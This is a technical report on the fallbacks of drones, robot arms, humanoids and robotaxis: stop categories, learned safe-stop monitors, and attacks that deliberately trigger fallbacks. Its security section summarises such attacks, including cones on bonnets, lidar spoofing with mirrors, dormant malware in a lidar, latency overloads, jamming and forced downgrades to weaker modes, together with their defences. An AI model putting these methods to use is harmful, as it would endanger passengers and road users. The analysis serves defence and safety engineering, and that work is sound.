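SORA's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. Suppose a crash affects 20 square metres in a town with 3,000 people per square kilometre, and 80% of them are safely indoors. An average crash would kill 0.012 people, so to meet the target the drone could lose control at most once every 12,000 hours. Over farmland with a hundredth as many people, the limit would be once every 120 hours. SORA uses the highest population density along the route and its buffer, so a short crossing of a town can determine the requirements for the whole flight. A parachute backed by strong enough evidence lowers the ground-risk class by one or two points, and each point represents roughly a tenfold change in risk.

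### The US rule on longer flights

Most commercial drones in the United States need an individual waiver to fly beyond their pilot's sight, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. Part 108, which the FAA proposed in August 2025, would provide a general framework instead. Flights would stay at or below 400 feet (122 metres) and start from controlled sites with FAA-approved boundaries (Inside Unmanned Systems, *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*).

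The rule was not final on 3 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing the rule since 10 July and that the legal deadline was 7 December.

Much of the dispute concerns right of way. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to drones, though not near airports or over the most densely populated areas. A pilot may struggle to see a small drone in time to give way. Drones would also depend on their radio receivers to detect the aircraft that do broadcast. The FAA reopened the right-of-way provisions for comment in January 2026. A later report from the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

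### One route over a town

The figures in this example are invented. A drone leaves its depot with 500 watt-hours (Wh) of usable energy for a customer 10 km away. The route crosses a town between kilometres 3 and 7 and passes a prepared landing field at kilometre 8. The drone has an airspeed of 60 km/h and a 20 km/h tailwind, so it uses 15 Wh per kilometre on the way out but would use 30 Wh per kilometre on the way back. Take-off uses 40 Wh, as do landing and each minute of hovering.

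At kilometre 6, it has 370 Wh left and these options:

| Option | Energy, including landing | Flying time over the town |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the depot | 220 Wh | 4.5 min |
| Continue to the prepared field | 70 Wh | 45 s |
| Land just beyond the town | 55 Wh | 45 s |
| Land in the town | 40 Wh | None, apart from the landing |

If the drone loses its link here, it should fly on to the field and hold above it if it needs to wait. It has enough energy to hover for two and a half minutes, return home and still have 50 Wh in reserve, but flying on takes a sixth as long over the town. Because of the wind, continuing clears the town sooner than turning back from about kilometre 4.3 onwards, although the halfway point is kilometre 5. The operator should load this switching point before take-off.

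If the drone loses satellite positioning instead, the field is still the better choice. The drone needs 90 seconds to get there, and a 3 m/s error in the wind estimate would put it 270 metres off. On the nine-minute flight home, the same wind error would put it 1.6 km off. With visual odometry accurate to 2%, the position errors would be 40 and 120 metres. If the camera data may be unreliable but satellite positioning is working, the drone should also use the field, because its operator has already checked that the ground is flat and clear.

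If a battery fault leaves the drone with 60 Wh, it cannot reach the field, but it can clear the town and land with 5 Wh to spare, at a site it has to choose by camera. That margin is so small that a clearly empty park below might be a better option. With 50 Wh, it has to land in the town, on the safest roof or open ground it can find. If its motors also fail, it can only come down by parachute, and the street it lands in depends on the wind.

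## When is it safe to stop a robot?

Cutting power to the motors is a routine way to stop a robot that is bolted to the floor, but it makes a drone fall. Many industrial arms have spring-loaded brakes that clamp when the power fails and hold the arm in place. It is harder to safely stop a robot that is holding a load, touching a person or balancing on two legs.

### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. The second column below gives the definitions from *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), and the third gives typical uses.

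| Category | What happens | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power is cut at once and the stop is uncontrolled | A light arm or slow wheeled robot with spring-loaded brakes |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then power is cut | A fast or heavy arm, or a legged robot that can first reach a posture it can hold without power |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and power stays on | An arm holding a load, or a legged robot that must keep balancing |

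An emergency stop must normally be category 0 or 1. The standard allows an exception if keeping the power on prevents further hazards and the machine monitors whether it stays still.

A robot arm can usually still stop when its camera image is doubtful, because it can brake and hold its position using only its joint sensors, much as a car can brake in a straight line without its camera. But a category 2 stop depends on working motors and control software, so it is a poor choice if the fault may be in either.

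### Protective stops and the separation distance

A person usually triggers an emergency stop, while a protective stop is automatic, for example when a laser scanner detects someone near the robot. After a protective stop, the robot can resume its program where it left off. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, covers speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot must always be able to stop before a person reaches it.

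The minimum distance is:

*S* = *v*(*t* + *s*) + *ut* + *b* + *c* + *z*

Here *v* is the person's speed towards the robot, *u* the robot's speed, *t* the system's reaction time, *s* the time the robot takes to stop and *b* the distance it travels while braking. The allowance *c* covers how far a person can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects them, and *z* covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

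Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot arm moving at 1.5 m/s. The arm reacts in 0.1 seconds, then brakes at 5 m/s², stopping after another 0.3 seconds and 0.225 metres. With *c* = 0.2 metres and *z* = 0.1 metres, the required separation is 0.64 + 0.15 + 0.225 + 0.3, or about 1.3 metres. It falls to about 0.7 metres if the arm moves at 0.5 m/s.

The formula also allows a graded reaction to a doubtful sensor. If an alarm means that the person's position is uncertain by another half metre, *z* rises to 0.6 metres and the fast arm needs 1.8 metres of separation. Slowing to 0.5 m/s reduces this to 1.2 metres, less than the arm needed before the alarm. The arm has to stop only if its sensors can no longer detect whether anyone is there.

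### When the stop itself does harm

Gao and colleagues warn that cutting a robot's power may make it drop its load. A vacuum gripper, for instance, drops its part when the pump stops. A gripper that uses springs to close and motors to open avoids this, as does a category 2 stop, which leaves the power on.

A robot arm that is pressing on a person should back away or let someone push it away by hand, because stopping alone does not release the person. If a hand resists with 30 newtons for each millimetre it is compressed, an arm that stops after compressing it by 5 millimetres keeps pressing with 150 newtons, and locked brakes keep the hand trapped. The arm can work out the direction of the contact force from its joint torques, so it can back away without a camera.

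A surgical robot may be holding a blood vessel closed when it detects an anomalous input. If its motors lose power, the grip may loosen and the vessel may bleed. If the whole arm locks rigidly, the patient's breathing can pull tissue against the instrument. A sensible design would keep the grip closed, let the arm yield slightly, and leave the surgeon to decide when to withdraw the instrument.

### Robots that fall when the power goes

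A legged robot in mid-stride can fall whether it freezes or loses power. Suppose a humanoid is 1.7 metres tall, weighs 60 kg and has its centre of mass 0.9 metres up. If it goes rigid while leaning by 5°, it hits the ground about 1.1 seconds later with about 530 joules, more than four times the energy of the 10 kg drone under its parachute. A person walking towards it covers 1.8 metres in that time, and the falling robot can reach 1.7 metres, so the person should be at least 3.5 metres away when the fall begins.

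Manufacturers acknowledge the problem in their manuals. The *Emergency Halt Procedure* in the documentation for Kangaroo, a legged robot, is to secure the robot to a crane or other support before pressing the emergency stop, which is hardly possible in a real emergency. Rainbow Robotics warns that the legs of its RBQ robot do not lock when the power is off, so it can slide or roll on slopes and stairs.

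Agility Robotics makes a humanoid robot called Digit for warehouses and factories. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, an earlier Digit had a safety controller outside its body and fell if it lost communication with that controller. The company moved the controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has stopped without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Every Digit deployed so far still works behind physical barriers. Agility plans to remove them with its fifth generation, which is meant to keep a safe distance from people.

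If a robot cannot avoid falling, it can still limit the damage by controlling how it falls. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), a robot that switched its motors to zero torque while falling suffered harder impacts than one that controlled its fall. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a learned policy that turns the robot and extends an arm to absorb energy. In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the policy reduced peak contact force by 68.3% compared with continuing the normal walking policy. These results concern damage to the robot, and a fall that protects its head could still injure someone nearby.

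### A draft standard for robots that balance

No published ISO standard covers industrial robots that must balance. According to the ISO proposal for a new one, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes such robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for personal-care robots, does not address industrial sites.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will apply to robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and may become unstable without power. The standard covers two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots in workplaces that restrict public access. It excludes robots in homes and robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely. A second part will deal with integrating the robots into particular applications.

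The standard was still a working draft in June 2025, according to *ISO/WD 25785-1*, a listing by Serbia's standards institute (ISS). By June 2026 it had become a committee draft, which experts review before a wider ballot, so its requirements can still change. ISS also lists a planned European version and links it to the EU's new Machinery Regulation. The regulation replaces the current directive in early 2027, so manufacturers may have to comply with it before the standard is ready.

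China is at an earlier stage. On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory standards for humanoid robots, including one each for mechanical and electrical safety, Xinhua reports.

### Predicting whether a humanoid can still stop

Until such rules exist, developers have to find out for themselves when a humanoid can stop safely. Three 2026 studies trained neural networks to predict this for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. In effect, the networks estimate the robot's recoverable set, the states from which its fallback can still succeed.

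*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied a G1 humanoid that picked an object from a conveyor cart, carried it and put it down. Its emergency stop moved the robot into a standing pose with its arms in a set position. In simulations that triggered this stop at moments throughout the task, more than a quarter of the stops were unsafe. Usually the robot stayed upright but its arms hit something on their way to the final pose, so the danger was greatest during picking and placing rather than walking. A robot with its hands inside a shelf may therefore need a different stop from one in an open aisle.

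On the real robot, the network correctly classified 94.1% of the unsafe states and 70.0% of the safe ones. In simulation, unusually high floor friction reduced its accuracy on unsafe states from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the robot tripped when it braked hard.

The Safe-Stop system in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) chooses between stopping upright and a damped fall, in which the joints resist motion but no longer balance the robot. One network estimates the probability that the stop will succeed, and another estimates how close the robot is to falling. The robot stops upright only if both estimates have been favorable for five readings in a row, or a tenth of a second. The stopping policy uses joint positions and speeds, the direction of gravity and the body's rotation, so a false camera image can't directly affect it.

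The system succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated stops, which started from recorded human movements it had not trained on. Most failures came at higher speeds, with the limit at around 2–3 m/s. In a separate test of Safe-Stop's decisions about whether to stop, 797 of 16,161 attempted stops would have failed. Safe-Stop wrongly approved 31 of these, but also rejected 1,491 stops that would have worked.

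Safe-Stop prevents 766 failed stops but causes 2,257 damped falls, so it reduces total harm only if a failed stop is at least about three times as harmful as a damped fall. A better protective fall, such as SafeFall's, would make this condition easier to meet. Long and colleagues also note that Safe-Stop ignores a third option, which is to wait, since a running robot that cannot stop now might be able to after another step.

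The team repeated five movements 30 times each on a real G1 robot. The three easiest movements produced one to three failures each, and the hardest produced 28. For the second hardest, the paper gives conflicting figures of one failure in 30 and a 50% failure rate. The team had not recorded the robot's pose, so it inferred falls from the networks' own outputs, which means the test is not an independent check.

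In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, October 2026), the robot instead switches to a balancing policy when a monitor predicts that it may not recover, or when its state is too unfamiliar for a reliable prediction. The team pushed a simulated walking robot on the pelvis, torso or foot, running 4,096 trials for each maximum push duration. They also tested a degraded walking policy with very noisy measurements and sensor blackouts.

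| Walking policy | Longest push | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Trials with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | No push | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Healthy | 0.3 s | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| Degraded | No push | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
| Degraded | 0.3 s | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

The degraded policy most resembles a robot with anomalous inputs. With that policy, the switch prevented more than half of the falls but interrupted nearly every trial, so the robot would have done little useful work. The benefit was much smaller with healthy walking.

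Under the most severe pushes, the robot's torso hit the ground an average of 0.58 seconds after a high-confidence prediction of failure. That may be long enough to start a protective fall, but a person walking away at 1.6 m/s would cover only 0.9 metres in that time, and some warnings were shorter than average. Feng and colleagues describe their predictions as uncalibrated. They demonstrated the system on a real G1 robot but did not measure how often it fell.

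### Removing the hazard, restoring the task and resuming it

A robot that has stopped safely may still be unable to continue its work. Gao and colleagues separate three outcomes, which a packing robot that has dropped a reel of components can illustrate:

- **Safe-state recovery** removes the immediate hazard. The arms stop before they hit anyone or crush the reel.
- **Task recovery** restores the conditions for the task. The robot finds the reel and grips it again.
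- **Task resumption** continues the work, and the robot places the reel in its box.

Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. The reel may have rolled out of reach, or a person may have picked it up. Restarting the software doesn't show where the reel is now. A saved plan describes the scene before the accident, so the robot needs new observations before it continues.

Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, tested a staged recovery on robot arms. When a camera image looked unlike those from normal runs, the arm took up to three steps, moving on only if the anomaly persisted:

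1. It paused for 4–5 seconds.
2. It shifted by about 2 centimetres, which also gave the camera a slightly different view.
3. It returned to a starting position like those that had worked before, and tried again.

In the first task, the arm had to reach a door handle while the experimenters blocked its view or led it off course. Without recovery, the arm failed all 20 trials, but with recovery it succeeded in 15 of 20. In the second task, a general-purpose policy had to put an imitation apple in a bowl. It succeeded in 12 of 25 trials without recovery and 15 of 25 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

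| Step | Door handle: successes / attempts | Bowl: successes / attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 / 48 | 3 / 37 |
| Shift | 3 / 45 | 2 / 31 |
| Reset and retry | 9 / 42 | 7 / 29 |

Resetting looks much more effective than the other responses, but the robot always tried it last. In the bowl task, the experimenters removed each disturbance after 5–8 seconds, so some resets may have worked because the disturbance was already gone. A longer pause might have worked just as well. The method also triggered many needless recoveries, often because the arm's own movement blurred the image, and missed some collisions with the door handle.

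*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model trained to follow longer tasks through their phases and detect failures from camera images. In 40 real packing trials, one arm picked up a reel and passed it to another arm, which put it in a box. The monitor detected 15 of the 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of those, so it completed 35 trials. No false alarm triggered a recovery, but with only 40 trials, the true rate of such false alarms could still be as high as about 7% per trial.

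Both systems mainly help the robot complete its task and should not be the only protection for people. RoboMonitor takes about 0.2 seconds to make each prediction, and an arm moving at 1.5 m/s travels 30 centimetres in that time. The robot therefore needs a separate protective stop for when someone is in its way.

### Is learned recovery another unverified controller?

Engineers add a fallback because they can't fully trust the learned controller. If the fallback is also a neural network, they can't fully trust it either. The two networks may also make the same mistakes, for example if developers trained both in a simulator with inaccurate friction.

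One argument for using a learned stop in a balancing robot is that no simpler option is known to be safe. Sun and colleagues point out that it is impractical to calculate exactly which states a humanoid can stop from. Cutting the power is easy to verify as an electrical function, but it makes the robot fall. A learned stop that usually works is better than a fall, even without a proof. This argument doesn't apply to an ordinary robot arm, which can brake and hold still without any learning.

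Another approach is to limit what the learned component is allowed to do. RoboMonitor, for example, only detects the failure and triggers recovery movements that engineers defined in advance. A conventional safety controller can also limit speed and force during the recovery. These limits work well for robot arms but less well for humanoids, which could fall if a limit blocks a quick step they need to keep their balance.

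Sun and colleagues overstate their results when they argue that their monitor can meet SIL 2, one of the four safety integrity levels for industrial safety functions, because it can recognise more than 99% of unsafe states. That figure comes from simulation, at a setting that also rejected 38% of the safe states, and the result on the real robot was 94.1%. An integrity level also requires evidence about hardware faults and the development process, which a test of prediction accuracy can't provide.

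The objection is therefore strongest where a conventional stop is available. A robot arm should use that stop to remove the hazard, and only then use learned recovery to return to its task. A humanoid may need a learned policy just to stop. Until there is much better evidence that such stops work, people should stay outside the area where the robot could fall, as they do with Digit, which is kept behind barriers.

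## Can an attacker cause harm by triggering the fallback?

If a vehicle stops whenever it detects an anomalous input, anyone who can produce such an input can stop it. Having the vehicle drive on instead may let the same person make it hit something. Robotaxis and drones are more exposed to this than factory robots, which barriers protect from strangers, because anyone can walk up to a robotaxi and someone with a transmitter can interfere with a drone from a distance.

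Some security designs make this dilemma worse. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes an architecture that hands control to a trusted fallback as soon as a detector reports a fault or an attack. The immediate switch protects the vehicle if its main software is compromised, but it lets an attacker choose when and where the fallback starts.

Attackers who exploit a fallback may have four different aims:

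1. Immobilise one vehicle, for example as a protest or to steal its cargo.
2. Trap its passengers, or expose them to someone outside.
3. Block a road or tie up a fleet.
4. Force the vehicle into a weaker mode before a second attack.

The first three are forms of denial of service, which means making a service unavailable to its users. The fallback may work as designed in all three.

### Cones, harassment and 50 robotaxis on one street

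In July 2023, Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco group opposed to the expansion of driverless taxis, began disabling Waymo and Cruise robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). The method required no technical knowledge, and on one night, according to Mission Local, four members on bicycles reached three cars in about 70 minutes.

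Stopping a car is more dangerous when it has passengers. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo, tried to lift it and threatened to kill its three passengers, according to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026). Waymo's support staff told the passengers they would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby. After about six minutes, bystanders distracted the man and he moved away, allowing the car to drive off shortly before the police arrived. Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026) describes another passenger who was left helpless while vandals attacked the car.

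Waymo's rule helps prevent a repeat of the Cruise crash, in which a car moved off with a pedestrian underneath it. Some passengers also prefer a passive car. When five men on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo in Los Angeles, the passenger felt safe behind locked doors and thought a human driver might have panicked. The men left after about five minutes. But locked doors protect passengers only while the windows hold, so the rule needs an exception for serious threats. The car could leave slowly if its cameras show a clear path and nobody touching it.

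A moving car can also leave its passengers exposed to attackers. Anchorage Daily News (2024) described a woman whose robotaxi was taking her home while several men followed in another car. She didn't know how to change the route, and the emergency dispatcher said the police could not send a car to a moving vehicle. A clearly marked button that redirects the car to a busy, well-lit place would have helped and cost little to add.

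The best-known attack on a fleet was a prank in July 2025, when the software engineer Riley Walz gathered 50 people on a dead-end street in San Francisco and they all ordered a Waymo at once. Nobody got in, and each person paid a $5 no-show charge (SFist, 2025). Waymo disabled rides until the next morning (Fortune, 2026), but only in the immediate area (Bedigan, 2025). The prank cost its participants $250 in total. If each of the 50 cars lost one hour in which it would have earned $40, Waymo lost $2,000.

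### Harmless objects and false obstacles

Researchers have also stopped cars without blocking the road. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched for flaws in the planning software of two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. They used only ordinary objects and road users that left the car room to proceed, such as cardboard boxes beside the road. They found nine flaws. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one kept it from reaching its destination, and one caused an emergency stop.

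One flaw came from a fixed safety margin that the planner added around every object, even one outside the lane. If the margin left too little space, the planner classed the lane as blocked, even if the car would have fitted. Wan and colleagues confirmed the effects in simulation and with sensor recordings from real vehicles. The flaws were in particular versions of the software, so the results don't show how many cars on the road today have similar ones.

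An attacker can instead make the sensors detect obstacles that don't exist. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors to create lidar reflections where nothing stood. A real test car running Autoware stopped in every successful trial, and its software classified the reflections as a vehicle with up to 74% confidence. In some trials the false vehicle appeared only a few metres away, so the car braked abruptly.

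The test car was travelling at 8 km/h, a speed from which it can stop in about 0.4 metres if it brakes at 6 m/s². From 50 km/h it would need about 16 metres, and there would be other traffic behind it. The low-speed trials therefore show that the car brakes when there is no real obstacle, but not how often this would lead to a crash.

Cars that share sensor data are open to a similar attack from further away. In simulations for *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), false data from another vehicle made a car brake hard on a clear road. The car could ignore shared data whenever its own sensors were sufficient, but it might then miss road users hidden behind other vehicles. Detecting those road users is the main reason for sharing data.

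Hallyburton and Pajic (2026), in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, went further by placing dormant malware inside a lidar and activating it with a light signal. They tested it on a real off-the-shelf autonomy system in a tactical vehicle, with three results:

- When the lidar stopped sending data, the vehicle made an emergency stop that looked like the result of an ordinary fault.
- When the lidar reported people who were not there, the vehicle took evasive action and eventually abandoned its mission.
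- When the lidar left out a real traffic barrel, the vehicle drove into it.

The lidar's manufacturer helped install the malware in a closed test environment, so an attacker would first need access to the sensor's supply or maintenance chain. That makes the attack much harder than placing a cone. Still, the same malware could cause both a needless stop and a collision, so making a vehicle stop more or less readily can't alone protect it.

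### Attacks that delay the software

An attacker can also make perception too slow to be useful. Many detection and tracking programs take longer when a scene contains more objects, so false objects can overload them even if the final output looks normal. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, explain when such a delay matters. If one stage normally takes a fraction *f* of the total processing time *T*, and the attack makes it *A* times slower, the system misses its deadline *D* only if:

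*A* > 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1)/*f*

Suppose processing normally takes 50 milliseconds and must finish within 100. A stage that accounts for half of the normal time would have to take more than three times as long to cause a missed deadline, but one that accounts for 5% would have to take more than 21 times as long.

SlowTrack, an attack on camera-based tracking that Gu and colleagues review, slowed the tracking stage about 450-fold and the whole camera system about 28-fold. The simulated car crashed in about 95% of cases, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. Gu and colleagues point out that if a fallback stopped the car safely, a similar delay would cause a loss of service instead of a collision. That would be a large improvement, but an attacker could still use the delay to stop the car.

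A direct defence is to limit how many objects enter the slow stage. With one such limit, called TrackShield, tracking time during the SlowTrack attack fell from 140 to 6 milliseconds and missed deadlines fell from 100% to 0.7%. The limit protects only that stage, so a delay elsewhere can still cause trouble. Limits can also remove real objects in dense traffic, so a car should prioritise the objects nearest its path. Otherwise, false objects could take the place of a pedestrian.

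### Jamming a drone out of the sky

Triggering the fallback is an established countermeasure against drones. The US Government Accountability Office's *Counter-Drone Technologies* explains that jamming the connection to the operator can make a drone land or return, and cites a report that found jamming to be the most common countermeasure. In July 2026, the UK's aviation authority issued guidance after a "dramatic increase" in jamming by the military and police, according to sUAS News' *Civil Aviation Authority issues guidance as counter-drone technology disrupts UK airspace* (2026). A delivery drone could lose its signal because of jamming aimed at someone else.

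Even a reliable fallback can help an attacker. *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024) reports simulations of the ArduPilot flight software in which one kind of sensor attack lasting a second triggered the failsafe every time, and the drone always landed successfully. Landing is the right outcome for safety, but it could also help someone steal the drone or its package.

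Removing the fallback would be worse. *Exploring Jamming and Hijacking Attacks for Micro Aerial Drones* (2024) reports that a small research drone with no safe mode crashed when its autonomous flight was jammed. *A Survey of Security in UAVs and FANETs* (2023) describes a test flight in South Korea in which a drone lost satellite positioning because of a jammer and crashed into its ground station, killing an engineer and injuring two remote pilots.

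The choice of fallback matters more. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) criticises the fixed reactions of most off-the-shelf drones, which hover or return home when they lose satellite positioning. The drone may then be unable to return home, and hovering keeps it within the attacker's reach. A drone that can navigate by camera could instead leave the jammed area and land at a prepared site, but the extra equipment adds weight and cost.

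### Forcing a weaker mode

In a forced downgrade, the attacker triggers the fallback because it is easier to attack than normal operation. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) describes an example in which the attacker first jams the pilot's link, which makes the drone fly home, and then sends false satellite signals that lead it somewhere else. If the link were working, the pilot might notice and correct the course.

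*SoK* (2019), a review of drone security, proposes that a drone could return home by replaying its earlier flight commands in reverse, which requires neither the link nor satellites. Wind is a serious problem because it pushes the drone in the same direction on both legs. In a steady 3 m/s wind, a drone that turned back after five minutes would end up about 1.8 km from its starting point.

Cars can have weaker modes too. Bello, Comert and colleagues (2026), in *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact of a C-V2X Denial-of-Service Flooding*, simulated automated cars that relied on radio messages from traffic lights. An attacker flooded the cars' receivers so that the messages did not get through. Bello and colleagues compared two fallbacks over 954 runs:

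| Fallback | Change in red-light running | Change in hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| Stop before the junction | +12%, not statistically significant | +18%, borderline |
| Keep driving on the car's own sensors | +68% | +16%, not statistically significant |

Stopping was clearly better here, even though it was what a protester might have wanted. The result depends on the simulated cars' unusual inability to recognise a red light with their cameras. Ordinary radio congestion also reduced message delivery more than the attack did. As the share of connected cars rose from 10% to 90%, the proportion of messages delivered fell from 61% to 26% without any attack, and the flood lowered it only to about 18%.

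Developers should therefore test whether an attacker could exploit each fallback. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) notes that some research on fallback controllers assumes that attackers cannot affect them. This assumption may not hold for the rule-based lidar path described earlier. That path avoids the weaknesses of learned perception, but an attacker who can create false lidar points might trigger it deliberately so that the car relies only on lidar.

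### What the defences cost

Cross-checking one sensor against another is the most obvious defence against a false obstacle. Yahia and colleagues found that a thermal camera showed nothing unusual where the lidar reported a vehicle. But a cross-check needs a rule for what to do when the sensors disagree, and that rule determines which attack remains possible. Suppose a car has a lidar and a camera, each of which independently misses 1% of real obstacles, and an attacker can deceive only the lidar.

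| Rule | False obstacle | Real obstacle hidden from the lidar | Obstacles missed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor detects something | Car brakes | Camera detects 99% | 0.01% |
| Brake only if both do | Car drives on | Car hits it | 2% |
| Brake if both do, slow down if only one does | Car slows | Car slows in 99% of cases | 0.01% |

The second rule protects against the false obstacle but makes the car far more dangerous, especially at night, when a camera may miss a real obstacle that the lidar detects easily. The third rule is the best compromise, provided that the car slows enough to stop once it confirms the obstacle. However, the car also slows for every harmless disagreement between sensors. An attacker could also cause disagreements deliberately, for instance by delaying one sensor's data. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, raises this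 possibility for future study.

Other defences limit the effects of a successful trigger:

| Defence | Benefit | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Reacting in proportion | A weak trigger causes a slowdown, not a stop | More risk if the danger is real |
| Moving to a safer place before stopping | The attacker can't choose the exact stopping place | Longer reliance on sensors that may be under attack |
| Limiting orders for one street | Prevents a pile-up of empty cars | Longer waits after a concert or match |
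| Remote confirmation | A person can recognise a harmless box | Staff time, delay and wrong answers |
| Sending police or a roadside crew | Can remove a cone or an attacker | Slow and expensive |

Remote confirmation doesn't always help. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo that got stuck because of cones that weren't blocking its way. It requested remote help twice, which made matters worse, and a road crew eventually had to come. The trip took more than ten minutes longer than planned. Remote staff also can't lift a cone off a bonnet, so only a nearby crew can fully remedy that simple attack, and a few people on bicycles can disable cars faster than a crew can free them.

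### Should a vehicle ignore repeated alarms?

A car that has stopped for three false alarms at the same corner could learn to ignore the fourth. This would defeat an attacker who only wants to stop the car, but one who wants a collision could cause three false alarms and then wait for a real obstacle or put one there.

The expected-harm calculation from earlier can lead to the same mistake. If the car treats three false alarms as evidence about the fourth, it may lower its estimate of the probability of real danger from 8% to 1%. This is below the 1.4% threshold for slowing down, so the car would continue at full speed. The calculation would be reasonable if a reflective shop window caused the alarms, but it fails when someone causes them on purpose, because past false alarms are then weak evidence of what that person will do next.

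If a safety controller reacts afresh to every alarm, an attacker may be able to make it switch back and forth between responses. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found that false objects could cause this even though the controllers worked as specified. In its tests, simple safeguards in the control software reduced the risk significantly but did not remove it.

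A safer response is to limit how often the car encounters the trigger. After a second unexplained alarm, the car could stay slow until it has left the street, and the operator could route other cars around it. After a third, the car could finish its trip and go for inspection. It would never become less responsive to obstacles. An attacker could still close a street to the fleet with a few false alarms, but that is much less harmful than causing a car to hit a pedestrian.

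### Why safety and security analysts rate the same stop differently

If an attacker blinds a car's lidar and the car stops, a security analyst considers the attack successful, even though a safety analyst would say the car did the right thing. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (2025), for example, lists lidar blinding and radar jamming as denial of service in its threat table.

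An attacker can also make injuries from needless stops much more frequent than they would be by chance. Suppose a car stops needlessly once in 10,000 hours, and one in 1,000 of those stops injures someone. That is one injury in 10 million hours, which a safety analyst might accept. But as Wan and colleagues point out, an attacker can cause the stop repeatedly and choose the worst place for it, such as a motorway ramp or the road outside a fire station. If one in 20 stops there injures someone, ten stops a night would cause an injury every two nights on average.

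A joint analysis would compare the possible reactions under both kinds of trigger. The figures below extend the invented harm units used earlier.

| Reaction | Real danger | False alarm by chance | False alarm where the attacker chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | 10 | 8 | 40 |
| Slow down, then pull over | 20 | 3 | 10 |

If there are no attackers and an alarm in fog has a 48% chance of being real, stopping in the lane has a lower expected harm (9.0) than pulling over (11.2). If the chance stays at 48% but attackers cause more than about 17% of the false alarms, pulling over becomes the better choice.

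Nobody can measure that share precisely, but analysts can estimate it from how easy an attack is and how much an attacker would gain. Cones and mass orders deserve more weight than malware inside a lidar because they need no special access and people have already used them. The share also depends on the design, since attackers gain more from false alarms if cars stop in the lane at every alarm. Analysts should therefore repeat the estimate whenever the fallback changes.

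## What shows that a fallback works, and when may normal operation resume?

Whenever developers change a fallback, they need new evidence that it works. This evidence is hard to collect because fallbacks run rarely, in bad conditions and often with damaged inputs. A car brakes hundreds of times a day, but it may go months without a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM). When it does perform one, it may be in fog or have an unreliable camera. A test on a dry track with clean sensors leaves out the conditions that make the fallback necessary.

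### What 300 clean activations prove

If a fallback fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of *n* activations in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is about 5%. At 95% confidence, 300 activations without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, *n* activations without a failure show that the rate is below about 3/*n*. If one activation fails, it takes about 470 activations in total to support the same 1% limit.

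Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 10 hours a day and perform a minimal risk maneuver (MRM) once every 1,000 hours. The fleet performs 300 MRMs a month. Reaching the 30,000 needed to support a failure rate below 0.01% would take more than eight years, and the company will have changed the software many times by then.

The calculation also assumes that the activations are a fair sample of the conditions that matter. If only 3% of them happen in fog, that is nine out of 300. Nine clean stops support only the claim that the failure rate in fog is below about 28%.

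### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Strength | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Creates a rare fault on demand | Covers only the faults that engineers choose |
| Simulation | Allows thousands of repeatable runs | May misrepresent sensors, tyres or other drivers |
| Track tests | Use real brakes and sensors | Few runs, with little or no real traffic |
| Formal proof | Covers every state in a model | Depends on the model's assumptions |
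| Field records | Come from real operation | Arrive late and may omit the outcome |

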